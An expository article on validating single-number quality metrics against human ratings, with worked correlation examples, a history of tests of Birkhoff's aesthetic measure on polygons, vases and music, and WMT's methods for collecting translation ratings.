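# Testing single-number metrics against human ratings

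## Metrics, human ratings and what a correlation can support

A scalar metric is a procedure that gives each object a single number meant to reflect how good the object is. The objects might be vases, paintings, translations or a chatbot's answers. People use such metrics mostly because human ratings are slow and expensive. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) noted in *BLEU* that human evaluations of machine translation could take weeks or months, while developers needed to track the effect of daily changes to their systems. A program that returns a number in seconds removes that wait, provided the number can replace the ratings.

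Researchers usually test a metric by collecting human ratings for a sample of objects, computing the metric's scores for the same objects, and reporting how closely the two sets of numbers move together. This is called meta-evaluation. The human judgement that the metric should predict is the criterion. It is defined by who is asked as well as by the question, so art students and shoppers who rate the beauty of a vase supply two different criteria. The result is often shortened to the claim that the metric "correlates with human ratings", which can support some decisions but not others.

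### Four kinds of metric

A structural formula computes its number by a fixed rule from measurable features of the object, with no training on human ratings. A famous example is the aesthetic measure that the mathematician George David Birkhoff published in 1933, which divides an object's order by its complexity. For text, *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists Distinct-N, which measures diversity as the proportion of a text's word sequences that are unique. Anyone can inspect such a rule, but nothing in its construction guarantees that the number tracks what people like, so that has to be tested by comparing it with ratings.

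Other metrics compare the object with a reference, a version that a competent human has made. BLEU, the translation metric of Papineni and colleagues, counts how many of a translation's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in one or more human translations of the same source. Plain counting has an obvious hole. The output "the the the the the the the" scores 7 out of 7 if the reference contains "the" at all. BLEU therefore clips the count of each word at the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference, which brings the example down to 2 out of 7. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions, p₁ to p₄, and multiplies by a penalty for short output:

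BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − R/C)) × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

C is the length of the machine's output and R is the length of the closest references, both summed over the whole test set. If the output has two words and the reference has 16, the penalty is e^(−7), which is less than 0.001. Later metrics in this family, such as BERTScore, compare numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves.

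An automated grader is a program, now often a language model, that scores work in place of a human rater. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, gave several language models the same instructions as the human annotators and asked for a yes-or-no judgement on whether a source article supported a summary. The models matched the human labels on 70 to 74 per cent of the summaries, while the annotators had agreed with one another on 73 per cent.

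The fourth kind, the reward model, learns from human preferences, and developers use its score to select another model's outputs or to train that model. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries, then used its scores to train the system that wrote the summaries. The same software can be an automated grader or a reward model, depending mainly on how the score is used. Gehrmann tested a 2022 translation metric on a benchmark built for reward models, in which the task is to pick the translation that humans had rated higher. On the hard cases from English into Chinese, the metric was right 86 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for GPT-4o, a far larger language model. From Chinese into English, it was right only 59 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for GPT-4o.

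### Correlation coefficients

The table gives invented numbers for five vases. Each vase has a score from a metric and a mean rating from several people on a scale from 1 to 7. Rank 1 is the lowest.

| Vase | Metric score | Mean rating | Rank by metric | Rank by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5.0 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3.0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 4.0 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 8 | 6.0 | 5 | 5 |

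Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Write x for a metric score, y for a rating, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The average score is 5 and the average rating is 4. Multiplying each score's deviation from its average by the matching rating's deviation gives 6, −1, 0, 0 and 6, which sum to 11. The squared deviations sum to 20 for the scores and 10 for the ratings, so the correlation coefficient r is 11/√200, or about 0.78. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

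The square of r is the share of the variance in the mean ratings that a straight-line fit to the metric's scores accounts for. Here r² is 0.605, or about 60 per cent. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25 per cent, and one of 0.3 to only 9 per cent. The same metric would account for a smaller share of the variance in individual people's ratings, which scatter more widely than the means.

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's r computed on the ranks, so it measures only how closely the two orders agree. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an object's two ranks and n is the number of objects. The squared differences for the vases sum to 6, so the coefficient is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

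Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Five vases make ten pairs. The metric orders eight of them as the raters do and reverses two, B and C, and B and D. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 80 per cent, and without ties it equals (1 + tau)/2.

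*Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (2025), on a system that turns research papers into web pages, reports a tau of 0.69 between its automatic readability scores and human ratings, and 0.22 for its aesthetic score. It presents even the lower figure as a sign of consistent alignment with human preferences. By the conversion above, leaving ties aside, the readability score orders about 85 pairs in 100 as people do and the aesthetic score 61 in 100, compared with 50 expected by chance.

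The same data thus yield 0.78, 0.70 or 0.60 depending on the coefficient, and metric developers have not agreed on which to use. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists the coefficients first used to validate well-known text metrics: Pearson's for BLEU, Spearman's for the chatbot metric AlpacaEval LC, and both Pearson's and Kendall's for BERTScore.

All three coefficients ignore the level of the scores, so adding ten to every vase's score doesn't change them. A high correlation is therefore not enough to interpret a single score. BLEU scores, for example, depend on the number of reference translations. Papineni and colleagues found that a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

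### Validity and reliability

Most specialists in educational and psychological testing think it is a mistake to ask whether a metric is valid without specifying how its scores will be interpreted. Samuel Messick defined validity in 1989 as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations that people draw from scores, and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) applies this definition to tests of AI systems. If a benchmark checks only whether a program runs, its scores are evidence only about that. However well the benchmark checks this, its scores do not support conclusions about the parts of the work that nobody checked.

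Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe a rival correspondence account, in which validity belongs to the instrument and consists of a real link, for instance a causal one, between the measurement and the thing measured. They regard the two accounts as complementary, because the correspondence account concerns what validity is and the other concerns how anyone could know it. The second question matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a score, so "validity" here means the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the score.

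Freiesleben and Zezulka write that measurements plus assumptions imply an inference. Suppose a shop wants to stock whichever vases score highest, and cites the r of 0.78 as its reason. The inference is that its customers will like those vases better. The assumptions are that the shop's vases resemble the five in the sample, that its customers resemble the raters, and that people who find a vase beautiful also tend to want to own it. Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, the shop would state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. If the raters were all art students, the shop might have to limit its claim to art students.

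A correlation with ratings is only one kind of evidence in such an argument. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls it criterion validity and describes two other kinds. Content validity is whether the evaluation covers the whole quality or only the part that is easy to measure. Convergent and discriminant evidence shows whether a score correlates with measures of related qualities and not with measures of unrelated ones. A beauty score that mostly tracked the size of the vase would fail this last test, even if it correlated with ratings because the raters happened to like large vases.

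Reliability is different from validity. For ratings, it is the share of their variance, from 0 to 1, that would recur with new raters of the same kind. Raters might agree almost perfectly about how old each vase looks, and those ratings would be highly reliable but a poor measure of beauty. A structural formula always returns the same number for the same measurements, but that repeatability is not evidence of quality. Low reliability in the ratings limits what a validity study can find, because no metric can predict the part of a rating that is noise.

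### Three uses of a correlation

Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) observe in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* that developers use metrics to compare summarisation systems, pick the best of several candidate summaries, filter training data, and supply the reward in training. These tasks use metrics in three ways: to rank individual objects, to compare systems' average scores, and as a target to maximise.

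The shop orders single objects when it ranks vases, and so does a program that generates ten summaries and shows the user one. Evidence that a metric can do this has to come from the item level, meaning correlations over single objects, and those objects must really compete with one another. If a test pools summaries of easy and difficult articles, a metric can reach a respectable correlation by detecting which articles were easy, which doesn't help in choosing between two summaries of one article. Dai and colleagues give a formula that avoids this by computing the correlation separately among the summaries of each source text and then averaging over texts. *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level* (2023) does the same with pairwise accuracy.

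The objects in the test must also be about as close in quality as those the metric will be used to choose between. Pearson's r is −0.5 for vases B, C and D alone, so the agreement over all five comes from the very bad A and the very good E. And because each decision rests on one score, errors don't average out.

A metric's errors matter less when it compares systems by their average scores. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for this and said that it need match human judgement only when averaged over a test set. Their example was the fluent phrase "East Asian economy", which is penalised heavily if every reference happens to use "economy of East Asia". Averaging helps because it reduces random error. Suppose that systems differ in quality with a variance of 1, and that a metric's score for one sentence equals the system's quality plus random error with a variance of 9. Single scores then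 correlate with system quality at 1/√10 = 0.32. Averaging each system's scores over 100 sentences reduces the error variance to 0.09 and raises the correlation to 1/√1.09 = 0.96.

The arithmetic holds only if the errors are unrelated to which system produced the sentence. Averaging does not remove an error that favours one system's style. Dai and colleagues cite a case from 2022 in which summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model, scored much lower on automatic metrics than those of the best systems trained specifically for summarisation, but people preferred GPT-3's.

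A system-level correlation also depends on which systems are in the sample. BLEU's original evaluation found correlations of 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers, but it covered only three machine systems and two human translators. BLEU did put the two closest machines in the right order. However, the humans scored 0.19 and 0.26 and the machines between 0.05 and 0.09, and a gap that wide is almost enough by itself to produce a high correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that the leading metrics reached correlations as high as 0.9 over a large group of translation systems, but that the correlations weakened among the best systems, which researchers most want to tell apart. Choosing between two good systems therefore requires evidence from comparisons between good systems.

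Being a target is the most demanding use of a metric, because training a system or selecting outputs to raise the score produces outputs unlike those in the validation study. Plain word-matching might correlate quite well with quality on ordinary translations, because ordinary translation systems do not write "the" seven times, but training a system to maximise word-matching would reward it for doing so. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and adds that a model that predicts human preferences well on common inputs will diverge from them on rare ones.

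This use requires two further kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that changing an object to raise its score also makes it better, which a correlation among finished objects cannot establish. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) uses the term "downstream validity" for the closely related question of whether gains on the metric improve performance on the end task. The second is a judgement of success that is independent of the metric. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) reports an experiment that used translation metrics to select training data for a small language model. Selection improved the translations according to most metrics, but each metric tended to score systems highest when their training data had been selected with that metric or one from the same family. The scores therefore could not show which metric was best for selecting data. Fresh human ratings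 of the optimised outputs can show this, at least until further training changes the outputs.

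## Birkhoff's aesthetic measure and its tests on viewers

Birkhoff (1884–1944), an American, worked mainly in algebra, number theory and the theory of dynamical systems. His interest in the structure of beauty began while he was listening to classical music, almost thirty years before he published *Aesthetic Measure* in 1933. The book applies one formula to polygons, ornaments, tiles, vases, music and poetry:

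M = O / C

M is the aesthetic measure, O is order and C is complexity. Psychologists began comparing M with the preferences of ordinary viewers within three years of the book, and two researchers in Konstanz did so again in 2023.

### Attention as a cost, order as a reward

Birkhoff divided aesthetic experience into three stages, in a passage from his book quoted in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015). First, perceiving an object takes an effort of attention, which grows with the object's complexity. A feeling of value then rewards the effort. Finally, the viewer realises that the object has some harmony, symmetry or order, which Birkhoff thought necessary to the effect. According to *Complexity and Aesthetic Preference for Diverse Visual Stimuli* (Nadal Roberts, 2007), he supported the formula by comparing a viewer, who invests attention and gets order back, to a firm, whose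 success depends on the relation between the money it invests and the return it earns.

The analogy supports the claim that M should rise with order and fall with complexity. It doesn't show that O should be divided by C, since the difference O − C would also meet both conditions. Birkhoff wrote that M might be any function of the ratio O/C, though in practice he used the ratio itself. If the function is increasing, it ranks objects in the same order as the ratio, so researchers can test the theory with a rank correlation without knowing the function.

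Birkhoff counted only formal associations toward order (O). These follow from basic properties of the object, such as symmetry, repetition and balance. His theory leaves out connotative associations, which include everything else the object brings to mind, such as the usefulness of a shape. Some formal associations are unpleasant, like dissonance in music, and these reduce O.

Order in a melody has little in common with order in a vase, so Birkhoff defined order (O) and complexity (C) separately for each class of object. Garabedian (1934) reports in *Birkhoff on Aesthetic Measure*, a review of the book, that Birkhoff described the basic problem as finding definitions for each class that make O/C yield the aesthetic measure. Birkhoff could therefore adjust the definitions until the measure agreed with his own taste, which makes that agreement weak evidence that the measure will match anyone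 else's.

### Three worked examples

For polygons, the formula becomes M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C. The table gives the terms for a square with horizontal sides and a regular six-pointed star standing on one point, following Douchová's calculations.

| Term | What it measures | Square | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 if the figure is symmetrical about a vertical axis | 1 | 1 |
| E | Visual balance, from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
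| R | For figures like these, half the number of rotations that bring the figure back to its starting position, up to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| HV | Fit of the edges to a horizontal and vertical grid, from 0 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| F | Unsatisfactory form, from 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| O | V + E + R + HV − F | 6 | 6 |
| C | Number of straight lines that contain all the edges | 4 | 6 |
| M | O / C | 1.5 | 1 |

The star has twelve edges, but they lie on only six lines. The two figures have the same order, so the star scores lower only because it is more complex. A figure's orientation also affects its score. If the square stood on one corner, HV would fall to 1 under these rules, order to 5 and M to 1.25.

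No polygon scores higher than the upright square. The positive terms add up to at most 7, so a figure whose edges lie on five or more lines scores at most 7/5, or 1.4. The best triangle, the equilateral, scores 7/6, and no four-line figure other than the square exceeds 1.25. Birkhoff called this result a "theorem" but immediately warned that such mathematics "becomes a mere game if carried too far". Science News recalls in *A Measure of Beauty* that when the soundtrack had made the film picture almost square, Birkhoff also said that the square's rank among polygons did not necessarily make it the best shape for a screen.

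The term F shows how many small decisions go into a fixed rule. A polygon loses a point if, for instance, it has an angle under 20 degrees, or two corners closer together than a tenth of the greatest distance between corners. Birkhoff introduced such limits with the phrase "for definiteness we shall demand", and Douchová infers that the exact values did not matter much to his method. They can still affect a score, since M drops by a third of a point if a triangle's smallest angle shrinks from 21 to 19 degrees and nothing else is wrong with it.

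Birkhoff defined complexity and order differently for vases. Complexity is the number of characteristic points on the outline: its ends, its widest and narrowest places, any corners, and the points where the curve changes from concave to convex. Order is the number of independent pairs of distances between these points that have a ratio of 1:1 or 1:2. He allowed at most four such ratios among the horizontal distances, four among the vertical ones, and two between horizontal and vertical.

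In *On the beauty of vases*, Hübner and Ufken (2023) calculate the measure for a simple S-shaped vase. Each side has five characteristic points (top, narrowest place, change of curvature, widest place and base), so C = 10. The vase is equally wide at the base, the change of curvature and the top, which gives two independent 1:1 ratios, since the third follows from the other two. The five points also divide the height into four equal parts, which gives three more. No ratio between a horizontal and a vertical distance counts, so order is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 and M = 5/10 = 0.5. This score doesn't show that the vase is uglier than the star, because the two scores use different definitions of order and complexity.

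### Birkhoff's own evidence

Birkhoff calculated M for several examples of each kind of object and reported that the values agreed well with his own assessment of their beauty. For vases, he used eight Chinese pieces. He did not rigorously compare the values with other people's ratings, and he acknowledged that his theory of vases was more questionable than his theories of polygons and ornaments.

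Birkhoff made his strongest claim about music, where he found that no good melody had a low M and no poor melody a high one. Garabedian thought this "only natural". In his view, the musical formula rationalised rules that theorists had already drawn from the works of the great composers and that could be found in standard textbooks. If the rules came from admired music, admired music will tend to satisfy them, so the agreement is weak evidence of how the formula would do on melodies that nobody has yet judged.

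The press made a stronger claim for the formula than Birkhoff had. After he was elected president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Science News reported in *From the January 9, 1937, issue* that the formula's value "conforms to the emotional judgment of those who look upon it". The psychologist R. C. Davis had published a test of the formula in 1936 and found little support for it.

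### Tests on polygons, 1936 to 1970

Birkhoff made testing easy by publishing 90 polygons with their M values. A psychologist could show the figures to volunteers, ask which they preferred, and correlate the answers with the published numbers. Hübner and Ufken count Davis (1936), Beebe-Center and Pratt (1937) and Wilson (1939) among the studies that gave M little support. But Nadal Roberts lists Brighouse (1939) and Meier (1942) as supporting the predicted relation between order and complexity. He also cites a 1968 review by Harold McWhinnie, who found that correlations between M and viewers' scores were usually positive but very low.

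Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, responded to these results in 1941 by deriving a formula from people's preferences. He took 64 of the 90 polygons, leaving out those with obvious associations, such as the swastika, and divided them into two equivalent sets. Seven men and seven women, among them artists, students, teachers and psychologists, ranked each set. A factor analysis of the rankings yielded a general factor, roughly the taste all fourteen shared. Eysenck then looked for features of the polygons that correlated with this factor and used the squares of the correlations as weights in his formula.

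The resulting formula has twelve terms. Rotational symmetry has the largest weight, 24, followed by vertical or horizontal symmetry with 20. Angles close to 90 or 180 degrees subtract 15 points from a polygon's score, and re-entrant angles subtract 8. Because the weights came from people's rankings, this is no longer a structural formula. It accounted for over 80 per cent of the variance in the average rankings, and for about 80 per cent again when Eysenck tried it on different people and different polygons from Birkhoff's set. The second figure is more impressive because a formula fitted to one set of rankings could easily have done worse on another.

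The terms still looked like aspects of order and complexity, but those connected with complexity tended to raise preference, whereas Birkhoff's formula lowers the score for complexity. In 1942 Eysenck therefore suggested a simpler rule, M = O × C, which can reverse the ranking of two shapes. With Birkhoff's own values for O and C, the square scores 1.5 and the star 1 when O is divided by C, but the square scores 24 and the star 36 when the two are multiplied.

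Eysenck tested the measure again in 1968, asking 160 male industrial apprentices to rank all 90 polygons in two sets. Birkhoff's M correlated positively with their mean rankings, but not significantly. For geometrical designs other than polygons, Eysenck found the product of order and complexity a much better predictor than their ratio. In the largest test, in 1970, Eysenck and Castle asked more than 1,100 people to rate a series of polygons. The correlation with M was 0.28 for art students, or about 8 per cent of the variance, and 0.04 for people without art training, or less than 1 per cent.

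Later work has partly supported Eysenck on complexity. *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (2015) reports from two experiments that people found polygons more attractive when they had more concavities, even with the length of the outline held constant. But Eysenck's prediction that both order and complexity would add to preference in any set of visual objects is harder to defend. In *Visual Complexity and Beauty Appreciation*, Nadal, Munar and colleagues (2010) asked 94 students to rate the beauty of 120 pictures, which an earlier group of raters had helped to sort into three levels of complexity. The pictures were either abstract or representational, and either art or not. Complexity had a significant effect for only one of these four types. Among representational pictures that were not art, people preferred the more complex ones.

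Munsinger and Kessen's 1964 experiment, which Nadal Roberts describes, fits neither formula. They showed 136 people random asymmetrical shapes with between 3 and 40 corners. Liking rose between five and about ten corners, fell until about twenty, and then seemed to rise again. Nadal and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from the word "complexity". Their raters' answers suggested three separate kinds: the number and variety of elements, how the elements are organised, and asymmetry. If these affect beauty differently, as Nadal and colleagues suggest, no single C can have the right sign for all three.

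### Preference or judgement

McWhinnie's 1968 review also contains a defence of Birkhoff. McWhinnie distinguished aesthetic preference (how much someone likes an object or how beautiful they rate it) from aesthetic judgement (an assessment of its aesthetic or artistic value). Expert opinion offers a standard for judgements but not for preferences. McWhinnie observed that psychologists had measured preference. Douchová argues that this runs counter to Birkhoff's intention, which was to evaluate the object's formal properties and leave out the viewer's background and personal associations. On this view, the correlations are low because M was tested against the wrong criterion, and she concludes that the negative results need careful re-evaluation.

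The defence is partly reasonable, since someone might recognise that a square is perfectly ordered and still find it dull. But it is less convincing for polygons than it would be for paintings, because a plain outline has few associations that could interfere. Birkhoff chose polygons of similar size and ignored colour and material to remove as many associations as possible, and Eysenck discarded the figures that still had obvious ones. Birkhoff also described M as a feeling of value that rewards the viewer's attention, which sounds much like liking.

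The gap between art students and other people in the 1970 study could reflect training in judging form or simply a difference in taste, since the art students were also giving preferences. An article in Studio International (1972) reported that artists preferred simple polygons and non-artists preferred complex ones. If so, a formula that divides by complexity would agree better with artists whether or not they were judging form. This pattern is uncertain, though, because Douchová refers to experiments in which artists tended to prefer less regular objects.

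The defence needs a study in which M predicts suitable judges' assessments of formal quality, made under instructions that separate formal quality from liking. Low correlations with preference don't rule out such a result, but they are direct evidence against using M to predict which shapes people will like.

### Twenty-five vases and sixty raters

Hübner and Ufken tested M on vases in an online experiment. They drew five S-shaped lines of increasing curvature, mirrored each to make the two sides of a vase, and set the sides at five distances apart. This gave 25 plain black outlines, all 300 pixels high and between 95 and 195 pixels wide at the base. Sixty people, mostly university students, with an average age of 23.5, saw the vases in random order. They marked how much they liked each one on a continuous scale from "I do not like it" to "I like it very much", which the program converted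 to a number from 1 to 100. Hübner and Ufken treat these answers as ratings of beauty, although they are preferences by McWhinnie's definition.

The vases differed greatly in appeal, with mean ratings from 15 to 71, and the raters agreed fairly well. Birkhoff's M, however, took only two values, and most of the vases shared one of them. Its correlation with the mean ratings was 0.20, equivalent to 4 per cent of the variance, and was not significantly different from zero.

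The reason is that M gives a point for a ratio of exactly 1:2 and nothing for a miss, however small. (Hübner and Ufken allowed a deviation of 1 per cent, but only to absorb rounding errors.) Tomáš Staudek had shown the problem in 1999 by changing a wide vase into a narrow one in small steps. His 15 vases received only five different values of M, and two of those values covered six vases each. A score with just two values splits the objects into two groups and can't reflect differences in ratings within either group. Its correlation with the ratings therefore depends only on how far apart the two groups' average ratings are, compared with the overall spread.

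Staudek added a tolerance margin, so that a ratio close to the ideal earns part of a point, reduced in proportion to its deviation. If the margin were 10 per cent and credit fell linearly to zero at its edge, a ratio 5 per cent off would earn half a point. The extended measure had a statistically significant correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, which accounts for 23 per cent of the variance. With only 25 vases, neither correlation is precise. But Staudek kept the same ideal ratios, so the improvement suggests that Birkhoff's all-or-nothing counting was part of the problem.

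Birkhoff's ideal ratios also seem to be wrong. His requirements implied that the narrowest part of a vase should be half as wide as the widest part. In the ratings, the best ratio ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, depending on the width of the vase. Liking also changed gradually over a wide range of proportions, rather than only within 10 per cent of some ideal.

Birkhoff left practical requirements out of M because he found them hard to formulate precisely, but one of them matched the ratings better than M did. Since vases are containers, he required the narrowest part to be at least an eighth of the height, or 37.5 pixels in these drawings. Four of the 25 vases broke this rule, and they received the four lowest ratings. The lowest, by a wide margin, went to a vase with a neck less than 5 pixels wide.

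Hübner and Ufken built their own statistical model from the curvature and base width of the vases. It included the square of each variable, because they expected people to like middling values best, and terms for the interaction between the two variables. This regression accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the mean ratings. A second version, which replaced the interaction terms with the ratio of the vase's narrowest part to its widest, also accounted for 96 per cent.

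Comparing the first regression's 96 per cent with M's 4 per cent would be unfair to Birkhoff, because his formula was fixed 90 years before anyone drew these vases, while the regression's eight coefficients and constant were fitted to the same 25 means that it then "predicted". On average, eight columns of random numbers would account for a third of the variance in 25 values. The standard correction for the number of terms lowers the regression's figure only to about 94 per cent, so it probably describes this set of vases well, but we don't know whether it would predict ratings of vases with different outlines. Eysenck's polygon formula passed a test of this kind in 1941. A fair comparison here would fix the regression's coefficients, then correlate both its predictions and M with new ratings of new vases.

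### Music without ratings

People still use M despite its poor record. Designers of vase-generating software have adopted it as the quantity to maximise. Others use Birkhoff's formula because it seems to offer a way to measure quality when no human ratings are available. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give this reason for applying it to written music in *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Symbolic Homophony Music Scores*. They knew of no collection of rated music scores comparable to the large collection of rated images available to researchers on photographs.

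Their version keeps the fraction but changes what goes into it:

M = (ω₁H + ω₂S + θ₁) / (ω₃E + ω₄K + θ₂)

H stands for harmony and S for symmetry. E is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pitches and rhythms are, and K is based on how far a compression program can shrink the recording. To train the weights ω and constants θ, the team collected 100 pop songs by human composers and had a program generate 100 more from the originals' chord progressions. They labelled the composers' scores good and the program's scores bad, and adjusted the weights until the formula separated the two groups. On scores held back from training, 93.3 per cent of those the model classed as human were by human composers.

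The labels record who wrote the music, so the team checked whether listeners would agree that the composers' music was better. Fifteen volunteers heard ten pairs of short excerpts, one by a composer and one by the machine, and chose the composer's as more beautiful 87 per cent of the time. This supports the labels as a rough guide to quality across the two groups, but it doesn't test whether the formula can rank two songs by human composers, or two by the program. The composers' music also had higher entropy than the machine's, which the team acknowledges is contrary to Birkhoff's idea that complexity lowers beauty.

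A companion study, *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Homophony Music Performance* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), applied the same approach to musical performance. It used 1,060 human performances as good examples, 234 mechanical renderings of the scores as bad ones, and 234 performances by an AI system as intermediate ones. The model classified 92.3 per cent of the performances correctly. Labelling every performance as human would have been correct about 69 per cent of the time, because human performances made up that share of the collection.

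The listeners' choices supported the labels much less in this test. Thirty-one volunteers heard five groups of three excerpts, each with one human, one AI and one mechanical performance, and picked the best in each group. They chose the human performance 54.2 per cent of the time, the AI performance 25.2 per cent and the mechanical one 20.6 per cent, where random picking would have given each a third. Even a metric that always ranked the human performance first would therefore have matched only slightly more than half of the listeners' choices.

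Xin Jin, the first author of both music studies, has since co-written a survey of the field, *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). It notes that Birkhoff's formula still needs testing against specific objects and human evaluations. It also warns that a label for who made a work means something different from a direct rating of its beauty, in discussing a 2004 project that trained a program to tell professional photographs from amateur ones. The same caution applies to labels that separate music by composers from music by machines. The survey lists a newer music collection, MADB, that includes overall ratings, so researchers no longer have to use a piece's origin as a substitute.

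## Collecting human ratings and measuring their agreement

Anyone who collects ratings to test a metric has to decide what to ask, whom to ask, whether people score objects or compare them, how many people rate each object, and whether to average the answers. These decisions define the criterion that metrics are tested against, so they can change which metric looks best. Many of the examples here come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which has run human evaluations since 2006 and has changed its procedure several times.

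### The question

The question put to raters should follow from the decision the metric will inform. A shop choosing its stock, for example, should ask people which vases they would buy. WMT (2026) has added a test of this kind, in which translation metrics must separate error-free translations from those with errors. A publisher could release the error-free ones without paying anyone to check them.

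Ratings depend partly on what raters can see. They may compare a translation with the source text or with a human reference. People who know only one language can rate against a reference, but they may penalise a correct translation because its wording differs. Raters who see one sentence at a time also miss errors that are apparent only from the rest of the document. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) raises this concern about a 2018 study that found no significant difference between a machine's translations and a professional's. The study used bilingual crowd workers, people recruited online for small paid tasks.

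Ratings even depend on what the rater saw a moment earlier. In *Beauty in abstract paintings* (Mallon, Redies and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2014), 42 people rated 60 middling paintings twice, from 1 (most beautiful) to 4 (least beautiful). They rated the paintings as less beautiful just after looking at paintings they tended to find beautiful (2.84 on average) than just after looking at ones they tended to dislike (2.68). Showing each rater the objects in a different random order, as Hübner and Ufken did with their vases, stops this effect from consistently favouring the same objects.

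### The raters

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) studied the choice of raters. They used ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English, all from WMT's 2020 evaluation. Both groups included human translations. WMT had already collected ratings from 0 to 100. Crowd workers had compared the Chinese-to-English translations with a human reference, while researchers and translators had compared the English-to-German ones with the source.

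Freitag and colleagues then had professional translators, six for each translation direction, mark every error with the whole document in view, a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A major error, which may mislead the reader, adds 5 points to a segment's score. A minor error adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. Lower scores are better, and a translation with one major mistranslation and two minor awkward phrases scores 7. Three translators marked each segment, and the researchers averaged their scores.

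The professionals' rankings were very different from WMT's. For Chinese to English, WMT had rated only one of the two human translations and ranked it last of nine. The professionals ranked both human translations first, and the two sets of system rankings were negatively correlated. For English to German, a deliberately free human paraphrase rose from last of ten to third, above every machine. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easy to rate. That can't fully explain why the paraphrase originally came last, since WMT's raters for German were not crowd workers.

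Changing the ratings also changed which metrics looked best. For Chinese to English, five older metrics that match words or characters, including BLEU, had an average Kendall's tau of 0.51 with WMT's crowd ratings, compared with 0.31 for all the metrics tested. With the expert ratings, the older metrics fell below the overall average, at 0.34 compared with 0.44. These averages come from only eight machine systems and were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence about the metrics themselves. The result for German was clearer, with the metrics' average Pearson correlation rising from 0.54 with WMT's ratings to 0.88 with the experts'.

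The professionals had more expertise than the earlier raters, but they also used a different method and, for Chinese, worked from the source. Another part of the study helps to separate these changes, because crowd workers and a second group of professionals used the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd's ranking of the ten Chinese-to-English translations had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with the MQM ranking, while the second group of professionals produced almost exactly the MQM ranking. Expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than the method, although each segment also had three ratings from the professionals and only one from the crowd.

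Experts are the better criterion for translation because a mistranslation can read well to someone who does not know the source language. They would not necessarily be better for predicting which vase the public will buy. Professionals also differ in which errors they find. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) proposes a protocol that uses highly skilled translators. They marked 90 per cent of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, while WMT's annotators had marked only 21 per cent of the errors that these translators marked. Some of the extra marks may reflect taste, but a gap this large suggests that WMT's annotators missed many errors.

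WMT has gradually moved towards having experts mark errors. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), its 0-to-100 scores came mostly from non-expert raters between 2015 and 2023. In 2024 WMT introduced Error Span Annotation, in which experts mark major and minor errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used this method for all but two of the human-evaluated language pairs in 2025, and MQM for the other two. One system came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one, yet the annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

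### Scores or comparisons

Raters can score each object or say which of two objects is better. Comparisons avoid the problem that two raters who think equally well of an object may score it 70 and 50. But comparing every pair of 25 vases takes 300 comparisons, and the results do not show whether the winner is any good. If each object is compared with only some of the others, its share of wins also depends on its opponents, and researchers need a statistical model to correct for that. WMT ranked systems by comparisons from 2008 to 2016, then switched to scores.

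*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the method WMT has adopted for 2026, which combines the two. Annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, mark the errors in each, and score each in steps of 5 per cent. Written descriptions define the scores. For example, a score between 45 and 60 means that the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision.

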